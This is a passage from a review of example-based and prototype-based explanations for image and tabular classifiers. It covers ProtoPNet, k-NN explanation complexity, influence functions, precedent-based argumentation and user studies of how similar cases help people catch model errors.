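A bird-watcher would have to check roughly 239 prototypes to be sure of a typical prediction, partly because the explanation has to rule out 199 other species. The number of classes cannot be the whole reason, though, because the car data set has 196 classes and needs far fewer prototypes.

The team concludes that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual ten-prototype explanations are misleading, but the averages do not quite establish this. A correct prediction about a car needs 12.3 prototypes on average, so ten may be enough for many cars. The test is also very strict, since it covers every combination of similarities within the limits, including ones that no real photograph would produce. For birds, however, the average is so far above ten that ten prototypes are very unlikely to be enough in most cases.

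Soria and colleagues also tried to shorten the explanations with geometry. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from another, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the second. A few known distances can therefore limit many unknown ones. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, this reduced the average explanation from 41.4 prototypes to 8.7 distances. On birds, explaining a correct prediction still took 671 distances, and explaining a wrong one took all 98,000 distances between patches and prototypes. The team suggests that an unusually long explanation could serve as a warning that the prediction is uncertain. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the method to newer prototype networks, which replace or add to several of ProtoPNet's components.

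### Whether people can use the matches

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether prototype explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. The team recruited 950 people online for 19 studies of four explanation methods, including ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree is a decision tree in which each test checks whether a prototype is present. The participants were not bird experts, and the team hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

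In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. They accepted 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions, but also 53.6% of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree, they accepted 66.0% of correct predictions and 62.8% of wrong ones, so its explanations hardly helped people notice mistakes.

In the other task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the right one. When the network's own prediction was correct, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. They succeeded 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, a post-hoc method that colours the regions most important to an ordinary network. So an explanation that is part of the model's calculation is not always easier to use than one that a separate procedure adds later. But when the ordinary network's prediction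 was wrong, participants with GradCAM chose the right species only 26.4% of the time. Kim and colleagues did not run that test with the prototype networks.

Participants also rated how similar the matching patches looked. Their ratings barely correlated with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06). The ratings did not correlate significantly with ProtoPNet's scores either, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real relationship.

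*HIVE* simplified both networks' explanations because people in pilot tests found the full versions overwhelming. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hid the similarity scores that ProtoPNet adds up, and asked for finer ratings than people can give reliably. The first objection is reasonable, since people can't follow a sum without seeing the numbers in it. But participants who saw the scores could have picked the species with the highest total without looking at the pictures.

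Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. The average answer was 6.2 points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. Participants therefore said they would give up more accuracy for explanations than the 3.5 points ProtoPNet loses, even though its explanations often failed to help them.

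### What repairs cost

Hoffmann and colleagues see their results as a reason for caution about prototype networks but do not reject them. They tried two fixes. One was adversarial training, which trains the network on images with small, deliberately harmful changes. The other was to compress a random half of the training images, so that compression no longer indicated the species.

| Repair | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Effect on the explanation |
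|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 56.3% | Tiny changes could move a match in 34% of photographs, down from 99.5% |
| Adversarial training | ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 58.8% | The same test succeeded in 27%, down from 93% |
| Random compression | ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 76.3% | Compression changed the similarities less erratically |
| Random compression | ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 77.7% | Compression changed the similarities less erratically |

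Adversarial training lowers accuracy by about 20 points, roughly twice what participants in *HIVE* would give up even for high-risk uses, and it only partly solves the problem. Random compression lowers accuracy little, but developers can use it only against a flaw they already know about. For example, a hospital that has not noticed the noise from one of its machines would not know to add that noise to its other scans.

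Repairs to the highlights have lowered accuracy less. SIC loses 3.7 points on dogs. An ordinary network built from B-cos layers, which make SIC's maps exact, scores 85.5%, so those layers account for 1.6 points of the loss and the comparison with three stored images accounts for the other 2.1.

Keeping the background out of the prototypes can even raise accuracy. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* describes a network that first separates the object from its background. It classified 91.0% of test images correctly, compared with 64.3% without that step. The step also raised the score for how consistently a prototype marks the same part in different images, from 28.4 to 66.4 out of 100. *ProtoMask* similarly uses object outlines to limit which part of the image a prototype can depend on.

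Other repairs try to make the prototypes clearer. In PIP-Net, a network that learns prototypes without tying each one to a single training patch, one prototype can mix several concepts. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a way to split such prototypes into separate concepts. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) leaves ProtoPNet unchanged and adds a second explanation of what each prototype represents. This may help a user who cannot tell whether a match depends on a wing's colour or its shape. But the second explanation is post-hoc, so it can misdescribe the network, a problem ProtoPNet was meant to avoid.

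## Does the nearest example tell why the prediction was made?

The nearest examples only partly explain why a classifier made its prediction. In a k-NN vote, the neighbours and their weights fully explain the last step, but they don't show which features made the cases similar or why the embedding network placed them close together. If a network makes the prediction without a vote, the most similar past cases may have had very little influence on it.

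### Which features made the cases similar

The problem appears even when a bank has only two past applicants. Applicant A had no late payments, had just moved house, and repaid her loan. Applicant B had four late payments, had also just moved, and defaulted. A new applicant has one late payment and has lived at her address for three years. The pairs (late payments, years at address) are (0, 0) for A, (4, 0) for B and (1, 3) for the new applicant.

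Her squared distance is 1² + 3² = 10 from A and 3² + 3² = 18 from B. A is nearer, so a classifier that copies the nearest case's outcome predicts that she will repay.

The new applicant's years at her address had no effect on the prediction, because her three years add 9 to her squared distance from both A and B. Only late payments can change the prediction. With two, she would be equally far from A and B, and with three, the classifier would predict default. A loan officer who sees only A's record could easily think that her years at her address almost changed the prediction, because that is where she differs most from A.

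The officer can't work this out from A's record, because it also depends on B. Suppose B had been at (0, 8), with no late payments and eight years at the same address. A would still be the nearest case, and the officer would see the same explanation. But only the years at the address could change the prediction, which would switch to default after four years.

Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, call the usual view that k-NN explains itself "overly simplistic". With hundreds of features, even one neighbour's record may be too much for a person to take in, and it doesn't show which features matter. The paper instead studies two kinds of explanation about features.

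A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. For the new applicant, having one late payment is a sufficient reason. Having lived at her address for three years is not, because she would get the opposite prediction if she had three late payments.

A counterfactual explanation is a version of the case that gets a different prediction, preferably one changed as little as possible. Here it is the same applicant with slightly more than two late payments, which in practice means three. Barceló and colleagues give an example with handwritten digits, using a classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest stored 4 or 9. Each image has 784 black or white pixels, and changing 13 of them turns the prediction for one particular 4 into a 9. Those 13 pixels show where the image would have to differ, which is the kind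 of information the officer was missing.

One case can have several sufficient reasons. Suppose a classifier approves an applicant only if she has a job and also has either savings or a guarantor. It rejects an applicant who has none of the three. Having no job is a sufficient reason for the rejection, and so is having neither savings nor a guarantor. Neither reason includes an unnecessary condition, but the one about the job is shorter.

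### How hard these explanations are to compute

Barceló and colleagues showed mathematically how the difficulty depends on the distance measure and the number of neighbours, *k*. In the table, "manageable" means that the computing time grows as a fixed power of the amount of data. "Hard" means that no algorithm can be fast on every data set unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

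| Explanation | Straight-line distance | City-block distance (sum of the differences) | Yes/no features (number of differences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sufficient reason with nothing superfluous | Manageable | Manageable for *k* = 1, hard for *k* of 3 or more | Manageable for *k* = 1, hard for *k* of 3 or more |
| The smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| The nearest counterfactual | Manageable | Hard | Hard |

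Straight-line distance is easier because the points equally far from two stored cases form a flat boundary, like the line at two late payments, and a computer can search regions with flat sides efficiently. With city-block distance, the boundaries bend. To find a sufficient reason with no unnecessary features, the computer starts with all the features and goes through them one at a time, dropping each one if the rest still guarantee the prediction.

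The computation is manageable only if *k*, the number of neighbours, stays fixed and small. With *n* stored cases, the algorithm for straight-line distance may check up to *n*^(2*k*) regions. For 1,000 cases, that is a million regions with one neighbour and 10^30 with five. For counterfactuals, Barceló and colleagues show that the exponent almost certainly has to grow with *k*.

Worst cases can be rare. In the team's tests with one neighbour, standard solvers found explanations in under two minutes, even for the hard problems, on data with hundreds of features and thousands of cases. But these results are for an unweighted vote between two classes. Most classifiers in this field use between five and a hundred neighbours and often weight their votes.

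### Giving each feature a share of the vote

It is often quicker to estimate how much each feature contributed to the prediction. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) estimates these contributions by rewriting k-NN as a small neural network that makes exactly the same predictions.

They use the fact that, in a vote among five neighbours, a class wins if its third-closest case is nearer than the other class's third-closest case. For every pair of stored cases from opposite classes, the network's first layer calculates how much nearer the new case is to one than to the other, in squared distance. Two further layers pick out the pair that decides the vote. The team then traces the result back through the layers to the features.

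The two-applicant bank has only one pair, and the difference in squared distance is 18 − 10 = 8. Late payments account for 9 − 1 = 8 of it and years at the address for 9 − 9 = 0. The loan officer could not learn this from A's record. The size of each share depends on a setting that fixes the point of comparison. With the value the team recommends, the share for late payments would be 4.8 instead of 8, but the share for years at the address would still be zero.

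Bley and colleagues tested the method on 11 data sets by replacing features in order of their supposed importance and checking whether the prediction changed. If an explanation has found the important features, the prediction should change early. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, the prediction stayed the same for about 59% of the replacement steps with their method and about 93% with SHAP, a popular method that estimates each feature's effect by removing features in many different orders. Their method did better than SHAP and a simpler alternative on nine of the 11 data sets, and it takes about as long as classifying the case twice.

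SHAP probably did badly because hiding a few pixels rarely changes a majority vote, which left little to measure. Although the rewriting is exact, the new method's shares are still approximate because the method spreads the credit over several neighbours around the deciding pair. A bank could reasonably use these shares to tell an applicant what counted most, but unlike a sufficient reason, they don't guarantee the prediction.

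### Does an embedding only move the black box?

These methods need features that people understand. If the classifier compares embeddings, the same calculation might show that the 412th number in the embedding determined the vote, which would mean nothing to a doctor.

The main objection to explaining predictions by similar cases is that retrieval only moves the opacity from the prediction to the similarity. If a black box converts a scan into an embedding and the closest past scans vote "malignant", the doctor still can't tell why those scans were the closest, because that depends on the same millions of weights as a direct prediction would.

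The objection is stronger because a network has no single measure of similarity. In *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025) point out that developers choose by hand which layer's output to compare and which distance to use. In their examples with handwritten digits and traffic signs, two common distances and their own method can each retrieve a different image for the same query. A developer could therefore show the doctor different past cases without changing the network.

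Their alternative avoids the choice. For each query, they briefly retrain the network to put the query image in a dummy class when a small patch is added to it. They then add the same patch to the stored images. The neighbours are the stored images that the network most confidently puts in that class. This may find images that look more alike, but the ranking comes from the retrained network, so it doesn't directly show how the original network classified the image.

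There is also evidence that networks can find the right neighbours using irrelevant features. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. PubMedCLIP, an embedding network for medical images, correctly rated images of COVID-positive patients as similar but relied on the wrong parts of the images. A user who saw two of these patients' images side by side would have had no reason to suspect this. On ImageNet, other networks based similarity on logos or on people in the background.

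The best reply to the objection is that researchers discovered these faults by inspecting the similarity. They used a method called BiLRP, which divides the similarity score of two images among pairs of features, one from each image. If two tumour scans had a similarity score of 10, BiLRP might attribute 2 points to the tumours and 8 to a mark that the scanner left in the corner of both. A radiologist could see that this match is worthless without understanding the network.

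Such an inspection takes work because two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, one from each image, which developers have to group into regions before anyone can look at them. A doctor comparing a case with five neighbours would need five of these maps. BiLRP is also a post-hoc method, so it could misdescribe the network.

People can also correct a bad match by deleting the stored case or reducing its weight, as Geirhos and colleagues did on ImageNet. This works well if the fault is in the case, such as a wrong diagnosis, but badly if it is in the embedding. If the network matches scans by the scanner's mark, deleting one scan lets the next one with the same mark take its place. The hospital would have to remove the mark from all its images or retrain the network.

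The objection therefore seems right that a list of neighbours doesn't show what caused a prediction, but it understates how much the list can help. A doctor using an ordinary black box has to take the whole prediction on trust, whereas the list lets her look at the scans and partly check whether they are alike in the ways that matter. She could still miss features she can't see, such as the traces of image compression that the prototype networks had learned.

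### Similar cases and influential cases

When a network makes the prediction itself, a user may also want to know which training cases led to that prediction. The most similar cases are often a poor answer. If the training set contains forty almost identical scans, removing one of them will hardly change the network, however similar it is to the new scan. Removing a single mislabelled scan of a rare tumour might change the network much more.

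In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang proposed measuring this directly. They defined the influence of a training case as the amount by which the loss on the new case would rise if developers left that training case out and trained again:

influence = loss without the training case − loss with it

Suppose a network gives its prediction a probability of 90%, which is a loss of 0.105. If training without a certain scan would lower the probability to 80%, the loss would be 0.223, and the scan's influence is the difference, 0.118. Retraining the network without each case in turn would take far too long, so influence functions estimate the result from gradients. A case's gradient describes how training on that case would change each of the network's weights.

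Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared influence functions with several measures of similarity, on two data sets each of images, text and tables. They set three minimum requirements for a measure that picks out training cases as explanations:

- Model randomisation: its ranking of the training cases should change when random weights replace the trained network's weights. If it doesn't, the measure ignores the network.
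- Identical class: the top-ranked training case should belong to the class that the network predicted.
- Identical subclass: the team merged the original classes at random into two large ones, such as "cat or aeroplane" and "frog or car", and trained on those. For a picture of a cat, the top-ranked case should still be a cat.

| Measure | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
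|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Distance between last-layer embeddings | Passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Influence function | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Influence functions scored badly because a few training cases had extremely large gradients and ranked first for almost every new case. The estimate multiplies the size of a training case's gradient by how well its direction matches the new case's. A case with a gradient of size 1 and a match of 0.9 scores 0.9, but one with a gradient of size 20 and a match of 0.1 scores 2. Hanawa and colleagues recommend cosine similarity because it ignores size and so ranks the better match higher.

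However, only the randomisation test measures faithfulness, and it is a weak test, since a ranking can depend on the network and still be wrong. The two class tests measure plausibility. Hanawa and colleagues reasonably worry that users will distrust an accurate network if it comes with an explanation like "this is a cat because it resembles this dog". But a low score on the class tests doesn't show that the influence function has misidentified the influential cases, because an influential case may well look irrelevant.

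The near-perfect score for cosine similarity is also less impressive than it looks. A case's gradient depends on its label, so the measure tends to pick training cases whose label agrees with the prediction, and it almost never shows users a similar case with a different label as a warning. Plain distance between embeddings is better for this, since it picked a contradicting case 12% of the time.

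Later researchers have kept using the class tests. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) uses both to evaluate a newer method of tracing predictions to training data. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that other recent studies found that the cases that seem influential can change with the stage of training and the size of the model. A user should therefore not expect one definitive list of influential cases.

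### An exact sum over the training cases

Yan and colleagues propose a different way to connect a network's decisions to its training cases. They express the score of each possible action as a sum with one term per training case. The sum is exact for a simpler model that imitates the network, but not for the network itself.

They take a trained network and keep everything up to its last hidden layer, which turns a case *x* into an embedding φ(*x*). They then replace the output layer with a linear model, which they fit by least squares to the returns of each action in the training cases, meaning how well the action would have turned out. The fitted score of an action *a* is

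score(*x*, *a*) = Σ α_i(*x*) · r_i(*a*), where α_i(*x*) = φ(x_i)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(*x*)

Here r_i(*a*) is the return of action *a* in training case *i*, and *G* is the sum of φ(x_i)φ(x_i)ᵀ over all training cases. The coefficient α_i(*x*) is the weight of case *i* in the decision about *x*.

If the embedding is a single number, α_i is past case i's embedding times the new case's embedding, divided by the sum of the squares of all the past embeddings. Suppose three past applicants have embeddings of 1, 2 and −1, and lending to them returned 1, 3 and −2. The squares add up to 6. For a new applicant with an embedding of 2, the coefficients are 1/3, 2/3 and −1/3, and the score for lending is 0.33 + 2 + 0.67 = 3.

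Lending to the third applicant lost money, yet his case raises the score for lending to the new applicant because his coefficient is negative. Yan and colleagues say that coefficients can count as the relevance of past cases only if none is negative. They found negative coefficients in all 250 decisions they checked from a network that bids in an electricity market.

The sum exists for any fixed embedding, even one from an untrained network, so its existence doesn't show how a network decides. The simpler model also has to choose the same actions as the original. Yan and colleagues tested this on three tasks that used real records but returns they had constructed. They also proved that the two models choose the same action whenever the simpler model's top-scoring action leads every other action by more than twice that model's largest error in reproducing the network's scores.

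| Task | Same action as the network | Agreement guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding for electricity | 99.2% | 95.5% |
| Approving applicants, using census records | 98.3% | 91.9% |
| Changing credit-card limits | 95.3% | 79.9% |

The agreement is close, but all the networks were small, with two or three hidden layers, the last of which produced only 16 numbers. The team had also trained them to predict the returns by least squares, so fitting a new linear model to the same returns largely repeats what the output layer had already learned. Yan and colleagues didn't test an image classifier trained to predict classes, which might be much harder to imitate.

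The sum also has too many terms for a person to read. For one bid, they list three training cases that support the network's choice of a low bid over a medium one and three that oppose it. These six add up to −0.70, so a user who saw only them would expect the medium bid. The other 13,426 cases contribute 8.70, so the low bid wins by 7.99. A weighted vote by every case in a table, such as ModernNCA's, has the same problem.

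In an artificial task with 500 training cases, Yan and colleagues removed the ten that most supported each decision and refitted the linear model. The chosen action's lead didn't clearly change. The sum therefore describes how the fitted model adds up its score, but it doesn't identify cases that the decision depended on. It also starts from the embedding, so it doesn't explain why the network represents two cases as similar.

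### Reasoning from precedent

Before accepting a similar precedent, lawyers usually ask how the new case differs from it and whether the differences matter. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2026) turn this practice into a classifier in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*.

Each feature in their system has a direction. For a loan, fewer late payments and more years at the same address might both favour repayment. A precedent forces an outcome if every feature of the new case favours that outcome at least as strongly. For example, if somebody with two late payments and one year at her address repaid, the system must predict repayment for somebody with one late payment and three years at her address. This reasoning is called "a fortiori" because the differences between the cases only strengthen the conclusion.

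If no precedent forces the outcome, the system simulates an argument between two sides. In the two-applicant bank, the side arguing for repayment cites A, who had no late payments and repaid. The opponent replies that the new applicant is worse than A because she has one late payment. The opponent can't cite B as a counterexample, because B is less like her in every relevant respect. She has fewer late payments than B and more years at her address, and both make default less likely.

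The side arguing for repayment can then reply that her three years at the address make up for the late payment. The rules allow this reply only if the system already gives years at an address more weight than late payments. If it does, the argument for repayment succeeds; otherwise, the argument from this precedent fails.

The loan officer now sees the relevant difference and the claim that is supposed to overcome it. She can reject that claim if she thinks three years at an address is weak evidence about a borrower. Ordinary k-NN made the same prediction without using time at the address, but she couldn't have known that from A's record.

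Peters and colleagues first developed their method to give post-hoc explanations of black-box models, but it was too permissive for that purpose. One rule let a difference between cases count as compensated even when nothing offset it, so the system could justify any prediction by any model. They dropped this rule for the classifier, which can therefore sometimes justify neither outcome and sometimes both. In either situation, it predicts the more common class.

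They compared the classifier with a decision tree and a random forest on four data sets. The table shows how often the classifier could justify exactly one outcome, and how accurate all three models were on just those cases.

| What the model predicts | Cases with one justified outcome | Precedents | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to a master's programme | 86% | 93% | 90% | 94% |
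| Customers leaving a phone company | 71% | 82% | 77% | 82% |
| Whether a terrorist attack was a suicide attack | 76% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 14% | 75% | 66% | 71% |

On these cases, precedents are about as accurate as the random forest. But the system could settle only one in seven of the reoffending cases. For nearly all the others, it found a winning argument on both sides, which fairly reflects how unpredictable reoffending is but doesn't help a judge who has to decide. The system was 95% accurate over all the terrorist attacks, but about 95% of them were not suicide attacks, so always predicting "not a suicide attack" would be about as accurate.

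The arguments are mostly short, with at most three steps from the precedent to the last reply, but they can branch widely if the opponent has many counterexamples. For the reoffending data, the average argument had about 72 branches and the largest had 1,093.

Part of the system is also still a black box. In these experiments, Peters and colleagues decided which features outweigh others by running SHAP on a complex boosted-tree model. They acknowledge this, and experts could write these preferences instead. The user at least sees each preference when the system relies on it, whereas an embedding network never shows what it treats as important.

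Arguing from precedent requires features that have a meaning and are known to count for or against an outcome, so it suits loan records and incident reports better than images. More late payments count against a borrower, but nobody can say whether a higher 412th number in a scan's embedding counts for or against cancer. To use the method on a scan, somebody would first have to record features such as the tumour's size and outline, work that embeddings let developers skip.

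## Do similar cases help people judge a prediction?

Similar cases can help people notice a wrong prediction, but they can also make it more convincing. Much depends on which cases people see. When all of them come from the class the model predicted, people tend to accept too many predictions. Including cases from competing classes helps people catch more errors but also leads them to reject more correct predictions.

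Experiments on this question measure different things. Some ask participants how much they like or trust an explanation, and a few test whether it helps them predict what the model will do. In the most common design, participants see a prediction and decide whether it is right, which measures how well they spot errors. The strictest test is complementary performance, in which a person using the model makes better decisions than either the person or the model would alone. An explanation can raise a doctor's trust in a model without making her diagnoses more accurate. If it leads her to follow the model even when the model is wrong (over-reliance), she may do worse than she would alone.

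### What people like

People generally like explanations by example. In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar and colleagues asked online workers to compare several kinds of explanation. They preferred similar training cases for images, sound and sensor readings, but preferred highlighted words when the model judged whether a text was positive or negative.

In *Cases are King* (2023), Gates, Leake and Wilkerson studied how best to present a similar case. Their system predicted whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, from facts such as how much the person had drunk and eaten. Each of 89 participants saw 12 predictions. Some came with only the most similar past drinker, and some added a table or text comparing the two people. Others added the most similar drinker from the opposite class, so a prediction of "over the limit" came with one person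 over it and one under it.

Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on how good its information was, how convincing it was, and whether they would trust the system in future. Adding the opposite case lowered the ratings, though the team had expected it to help. Participants found the nearest case alone more convincing than the two cases together. Explanations with a comparison table scored about 0.4 points higher for information and 0.3 higher for trust.

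However, about half of the 12 predictions were wrong, and the team didn't tell participants which ones. A system that is wrong half the time deserves little trust, so the explanation participants found least convincing may have helped them most. Gates and colleagues also describe a 2006 study by Doyle and colleagues in which opposite cases made little difference overall but were useful when participants thought the recommendation was wrong.

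There is less evidence on whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. Gates and colleagues report that Warren and colleagues tested this in 2023, also with predictions about alcohol. Participants learned to predict the system slightly better from counterfactuals (what would have changed the prediction) than from causal explanations. The results also raised the concern that people overestimate how well they understand causes.

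### Similar images against heat maps

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested how well 320 people without special training could spot a network's errors. Each participant saw a photograph, the network's label for it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heat map of the pixels that mattered most, and others saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and made ordinary errors on another third. The remaining third were adversarial, meaning the team had altered them slightly to fool the network.

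| Participants saw the label, the confidence and | Everyday objects (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| A GradCAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| An Extremal Perturbation heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| A map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar photographs helped most with everyday objects. In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, but the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater clearly lacked. With dogs, the nearest photographs often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the right one, and participants did significantly worse with these photographs than with no explanation.

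Much of the difficulty with dogs came from the adversarial images. When the team left these out and weighted the rest by how common they are in practice, participants who saw similar photographs judged 82.9% of the dog labels correctly. This was the best result of any group, but a simple rule that accepts every label with at least 50% confidence would have been right 81.1% of the time.

The map of the most noticeable object did not depend on the network, but on ordinary ImageNet photographs it helped participants about as much as the real heat maps did. An explanation can help users without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's invented display had suggested.

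The team also tested 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time and the five who saw heat maps 68.0%, but these groups are too small to establish much.

### Why a good match can mislead

A display that shows only training photographs from the predicted class will usually include a good match, even if the prediction is wrong. The network chose that class because something about the new photograph resembled it, so searching all the class's training photographs for the most similar ones is likely to turn up a lookalike.

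Suppose a bird classifier is right 85% of the time, and the search finds a convincing lookalike for 95% of its right predictions and 85% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 predictions, about 808 right ones and 128 wrong ones would have a lookalike. A user who sees a convincing lookalike should raise her confidence only from 85% to about 86%. To learn more, she would need to know whether another species matches even better, but the display leaves out other species.

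Two experiments with birds tested ways to supply the missing evidence. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen marked the matching parts of the images. Their system finds the 50 stored photographs nearest to the new one and divides each image into 49 patches. It then re-ranks the 50 by their five best pairs of matching patches and predicts the most common species among the top 20. Participants saw up to five of those 20 photographs that showed the predicted species, with the matching patches outlined. Other participants saw similar photographs from an ordinary k-NN classifier, or no explanation. Across birds and everyday objects, 709 people took part.

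*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead varied which photographs people saw. Of the 60 participants, 33 saw five similar photographs of the predicted species, and 27 saw one photograph from each of the five species the classifier ranked most likely. The table shows the results for birds in both experiments.

| Experiment | Display | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected |
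|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No explanation | 90% | 41% |
| 2022 | Similar photographs of the predicted species | 96% | 33% |
| 2022 | Similar photographs with matching parts marked | 86% | 53% |
| 2023 | Similar photographs of the predicted species | 91% | 22% |
| 2023 | One photograph from each of five likely species | 80% | 49% |

In the 2022 experiment, people who saw ordinary neighbours caught fewer errors than people who saw no explanation. Those neighbours had voted for the prediction, so even a faithful explanation can increase over-reliance if it leaves out the opposing votes. *HIVE* had found a similar weakness in prototype networks, where participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions.

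Marking the matching parts probably helped because participants could see when a match depended on the background. In one of the team's examples, ordinary k-NN labelled a photograph of an ibex as a parachute because it had clouds in a blue sky, as the parachute photographs did. The re-ranked neighbours were also more varied. However, this system classified 83.3% of the birds correctly by itself, compared with 85.5% for ordinary k-NN.

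Seeing photographs of rival species made participants in the 2023 experiment more suspicious of every prediction, but also better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. They accepted right predictions 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones when the display showed only the predicted species, and 29 points more often when it included rivals. People in the pub experiment had rated this kind of display worst. The two tasks differ a lot, but people's preferences are a poor guide to which displays help them find errors.

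Results for everyday objects are harder to reconcile. Similar photographs helped people in the 2021 experiment, but in the 2022 experiment, people who saw k-NN neighbours judged 75.8% of ImageNet predictions correctly, compared with 81.6% for people who saw no explanation. The most likely reason is that each group in 2022 judged a different classifier on different images. The 2021 comparison is more reliable because all the groups judged the same network.

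### Catching errors when errors are rare

These experiments contain far more errors than people would meet in practice. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues sampled 300 right and 300 wrong predictions, but their classifier is right about 88.6% of the time. If people behaved in the same way on 1,000 ordinary predictions, the results would be:

| Display | Errors caught, out of 114 | Right predictions rejected, out of 886 | Correct judgements |
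|---|---|---|---|
| Only the predicted species | 25 | 80 | 83% |
| Five likely species | 56 | 179 | 76% |
| No human check | 0 | 0 | 89% |

Showing the rival species now lowers overall accuracy, because people reject 99 more right predictions while catching 31 more errors. That trade is worthwhile if accepting an error does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right prediction, which could easily be true of a missed cancer but is unlikely for a misnamed bird. With either display, people are also less accurate than if they had accepted every prediction, which is unsurprising when people who don't know birds check a classifier trained to identify them.

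The networks in these studies are old, and more accurate ones make this problem worse. The display with rival species would lead to more correct judgements overall only if the classifier were right less than about 71% of the time. People might also check less carefully if they rarely saw an error, but none of these experiments tested that.

A second network made better use of the same kind of evidence than people did. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues trained it to compare the new photograph with the nearest one from each of the ten species the classifier ranked most likely, and multiplied its scores by the classifier's probabilities. For example, if two species have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 but comparison scores of 0.3 and 0.9, the products are 0.15 and 0.36, so the prediction changes to the second species. This method raised accuracy on birds from 85.8% to 88.6%. The photographs of competing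 species therefore contained evidence that could correct the classifier, but people without training could use only some of it.

### Showing where the model has been wrong

A display of similar cases can also show whether the model predicted them correctly. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning. Half of them judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. They decided 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with a model's prediction. For eight of these, they also saw how much each feature or word had contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar training cases, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

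| Task | Person alone | With feature explanations | With similar cases | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

People shown similar cases did better than both the model and people working alone. They did more than copy the neighbours' true labels, which would have given them only 63% accuracy on income and 60% on professions. People shown feature explanations followed more of the model's wrong predictions. One participant said the highlighted words made them "think less".

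The published counts suggest that similar cases helped mainly when participants could see that the model had misclassified them. Participants who saw similar cases faced 78 wrong predictions. In 23 of these, the model had also been wrong about both neighbours, and participants gave the right answer 20 times. In 33, the model had been right about both neighbours, and participants gave the right answer only nine times. Correctly classified neighbours thus gave little protection against a wrong prediction and may have falsely reassured participants.

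People sometimes also learned something about the task from the neighbours. One participant first guessed that a biography described a psychologist, but changed the answer to teacher after noticing that a similar biography mentioned the same organisation.

The study was small, and Chen, Liao and colleagues treat its statistics as exploratory. They also chose many cases that the models got wrong. On ordinary cases, the income model is right 80.8% of the time and the profession model 75.4%. If participants were as accurate on the models' right and wrong predictions as they were in the study, they would score about 81% on income and 76% on profession, practically the same as the models alone.

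The warning also depends on the model making mistakes on its training cases. A network that has memorised its training set would be right about nearly every neighbour, so users would rarely see two mistakes. Developers could avoid this problem by showing predictions from a version of the model that was not trained on those neighbours.

### Trials with clinicians

The largest trial did not find that doctors get more out of similar cases than people who know little about birds, although doctors already know what different diagnoses look like. For *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them qualified dermatologists. The participants diagnosed images of skin lesions, choosing from seven categories, then reconsidered each diagnosis with help from a network.

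Participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the network's probabilities for the seven diagnoses. It did not improve when they saw similar images with known diagnoses, found by the same network. Participants spent 16.5 seconds on a case with similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds with probabilities, and opened fewer of the images as the trial went on.

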